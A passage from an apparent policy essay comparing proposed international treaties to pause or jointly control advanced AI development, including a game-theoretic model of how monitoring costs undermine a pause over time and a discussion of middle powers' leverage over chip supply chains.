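| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
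| Notice to leave | 12 months | 4 months |
| What a leaver must do | Hand over or disable its AI chips and chip-making equipment | Cite extraordinary events |
| If members can't agree on when to relax the limits | The limits stay | The limits lapse unless members extend them |

The last row probably matters most. Under Finke's terms, a government that wanted to resume development would only have to refuse an extension, much as Trump ended the New START limits by doing nothing. Companies could also spend the fifth year preparing to race. Under the draft treaty, changing the restrictions requires consensus, so a single member of the executive council could keep them in place long after the danger had passed.

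The notice periods differ because Finke worries about a country outside the agreement suddenly catching up, while Scher and colleagues worry about a member leaving. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so under Finke's proposal members would need to be able to leave about that quickly to stay ahead. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a departing country would have to give up its chips before leaving and would remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

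A sovereigntist could reasonably say that the draft treaty allows withdrawal formally but not in practice. The treaty's defenders can cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb less than four years later. Finke's terms would be much easier to sign, but they assume that members cannot shut down one another's data centres, so the main penalty for breaking them would be a damaged reputation.

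### Why a pause gets harder to police

An agreement to stop might be hard to sustain even if both sides wanted it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development for 36 months when one is six months behind the other. If the country that was behind secretly resumed development while the leader kept waiting, it would take 12 months to catch up, because it learns a lot from the leader's work at first and less as the gap closes.

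Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example. A country that starts cheating later begins from the same place but with more computing power, so it catches up sooner. The time it needs falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of compliance, and to 5.7 after two. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond, even though the visible gap has not changed.

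Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being stopped. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts and both get 1. Cheating then stops paying once the chance of discovery in time reaches about 32%. As the time to catch up shrinks, monitors have to be quicker to give the same chance, which costs more. In Gan's formula, the monthly rate of detection must be at least

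0.383 / *w*

where *w* is the number of months the cheater needs to catch up. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than that for monitoring. At the assumed price, they can afford a rate of 0.056 a month, which is enough as long as *w* is at least 6.9.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Value of pausing after that cost |
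|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay. They begin to prefer racing at month 18.9. If they also committed to the same amount of safety research and could check it, a pause would be safer and therefore worth more, so cooperation could last until month 25.5. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last at least until month 31.8, when the model stops applying because a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled end of the pause. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause.

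Gan chose most of the important inputs rather than measuring them, including the price of monitoring, the growth of computing power and the values that governments place on survival and control. Gan also set the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both sides pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. The six-month gap and the 12 months to catch up come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrank too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

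Other changes have larger effects. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause would work at the assumed price of monitoring. Gan also tried the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race at full speed has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then consider a race too dangerous to restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. Cooperation would work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

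These dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more believable than the numbers, since it requires only that computing power keeps growing and that cheating is advantageous if nobody detects it in time. The model also counts only the financial cost of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman argued that arms inspections can expose a country to attack, and that risk would make an AI pause even harder.

Finke's five years and Scher and colleagues' possible decades are much longer than 18.9 months. If the amount of computing power stopped growing, a cheater in Gan's model would take equally long to catch up no matter when it started, and the pause would not weaken in this way. The draft treaty would ban research into better AI chips and track new chips, but factories could still make them. Gan's result is a good argument for limiting how many they make as well.

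### Why would a leader share?

The most obvious objection to all these proposals is that the leading country would give away its advantage. Forethought answers that the United States would get money, skilled people and a secure supply of chips from its partners, and would keep control of most decisions. Intelsat shows that a leading country may invite others in without much pressure. But in the 1960s the United States hoped that sharing would help win over poor countries. Trump wants to stay ahead, and sharing would make that harder.

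A better reason for the leader to settle terms is that it may not be sure of winning the race, or of surviving if it wins, but this will persuade its government only if the government believes it. Forethought thinks an international project is much more likely if American leaders come to expect AI to improve itself extremely quickly, but that they probably won't come to expect this. Scher and colleagues similarly expect support for a halt to come from leaders who understand the risk. Both count on leaders changing their minds, which better treaty terms alone cannot bring about.

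Another objection is that if a joint project were the only body allowed to build superintelligence, whoever controlled it could become more powerful than any government. Finke notes that states might refuse to create such a project for this reason. Forethought lists concentration of power among its own main doubts about a joint project, especially compared with development by well-regulated private companies.

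Forethought replies that several democracies would watch one another more closely than one government would watch itself, since each would fear losing out to the rest. Scher and colleagues make a related argument for stopping altogether. They think that on the present path, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Both arguments are persuasive if the alternative is a single American company or agency far ahead of everyone else. They are weaker while several companies in two countries are close rivals, because a joint project that banned all the others would itself create a monopoly. A pause avoids that problem, but it requires powerful inspectors and a great deal of surveillance.

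### What middle powers could do first

Countries that can't build AGI themselves could still affect the terms. Forethought proposes that a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that advanced chip factories need, and Japan, South Korea and Germany are also essential to the chip industry. Together they could offer a guaranteed supply of chips and equipment in return for votes and kill switches. They could also threaten to withhold supplies, close their markets to American AI or start their own project.

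Forethought admits that such threats look far-fetched today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they think AGI is close and fear losing all influence. The coalition would also ask for fairly little, since the United States would keep its majority.

The United States would probably try to make separate deals with members of the coalition, as it has done with African governments over pathogen samples. The coalition has more leverage than those governments because a drug company needs a sample from only one country, whereas a chip factory needs every link in its supply chain. Even one supplier that holds out can seriously disrupt production. But withholding equipment slows only the production of new chips and does not affect those already in American data centres. The coalition's influence will shrink as the United States buys more chips and builds more of its own factories.

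Intelsat's European members could accept weak terms in 1964 because they expected to be stronger when they renegotiated. Middle powers bargaining over AGI would be wise to expect to be weaker by then, and to insist on their votes and kill switches in the first agreement.
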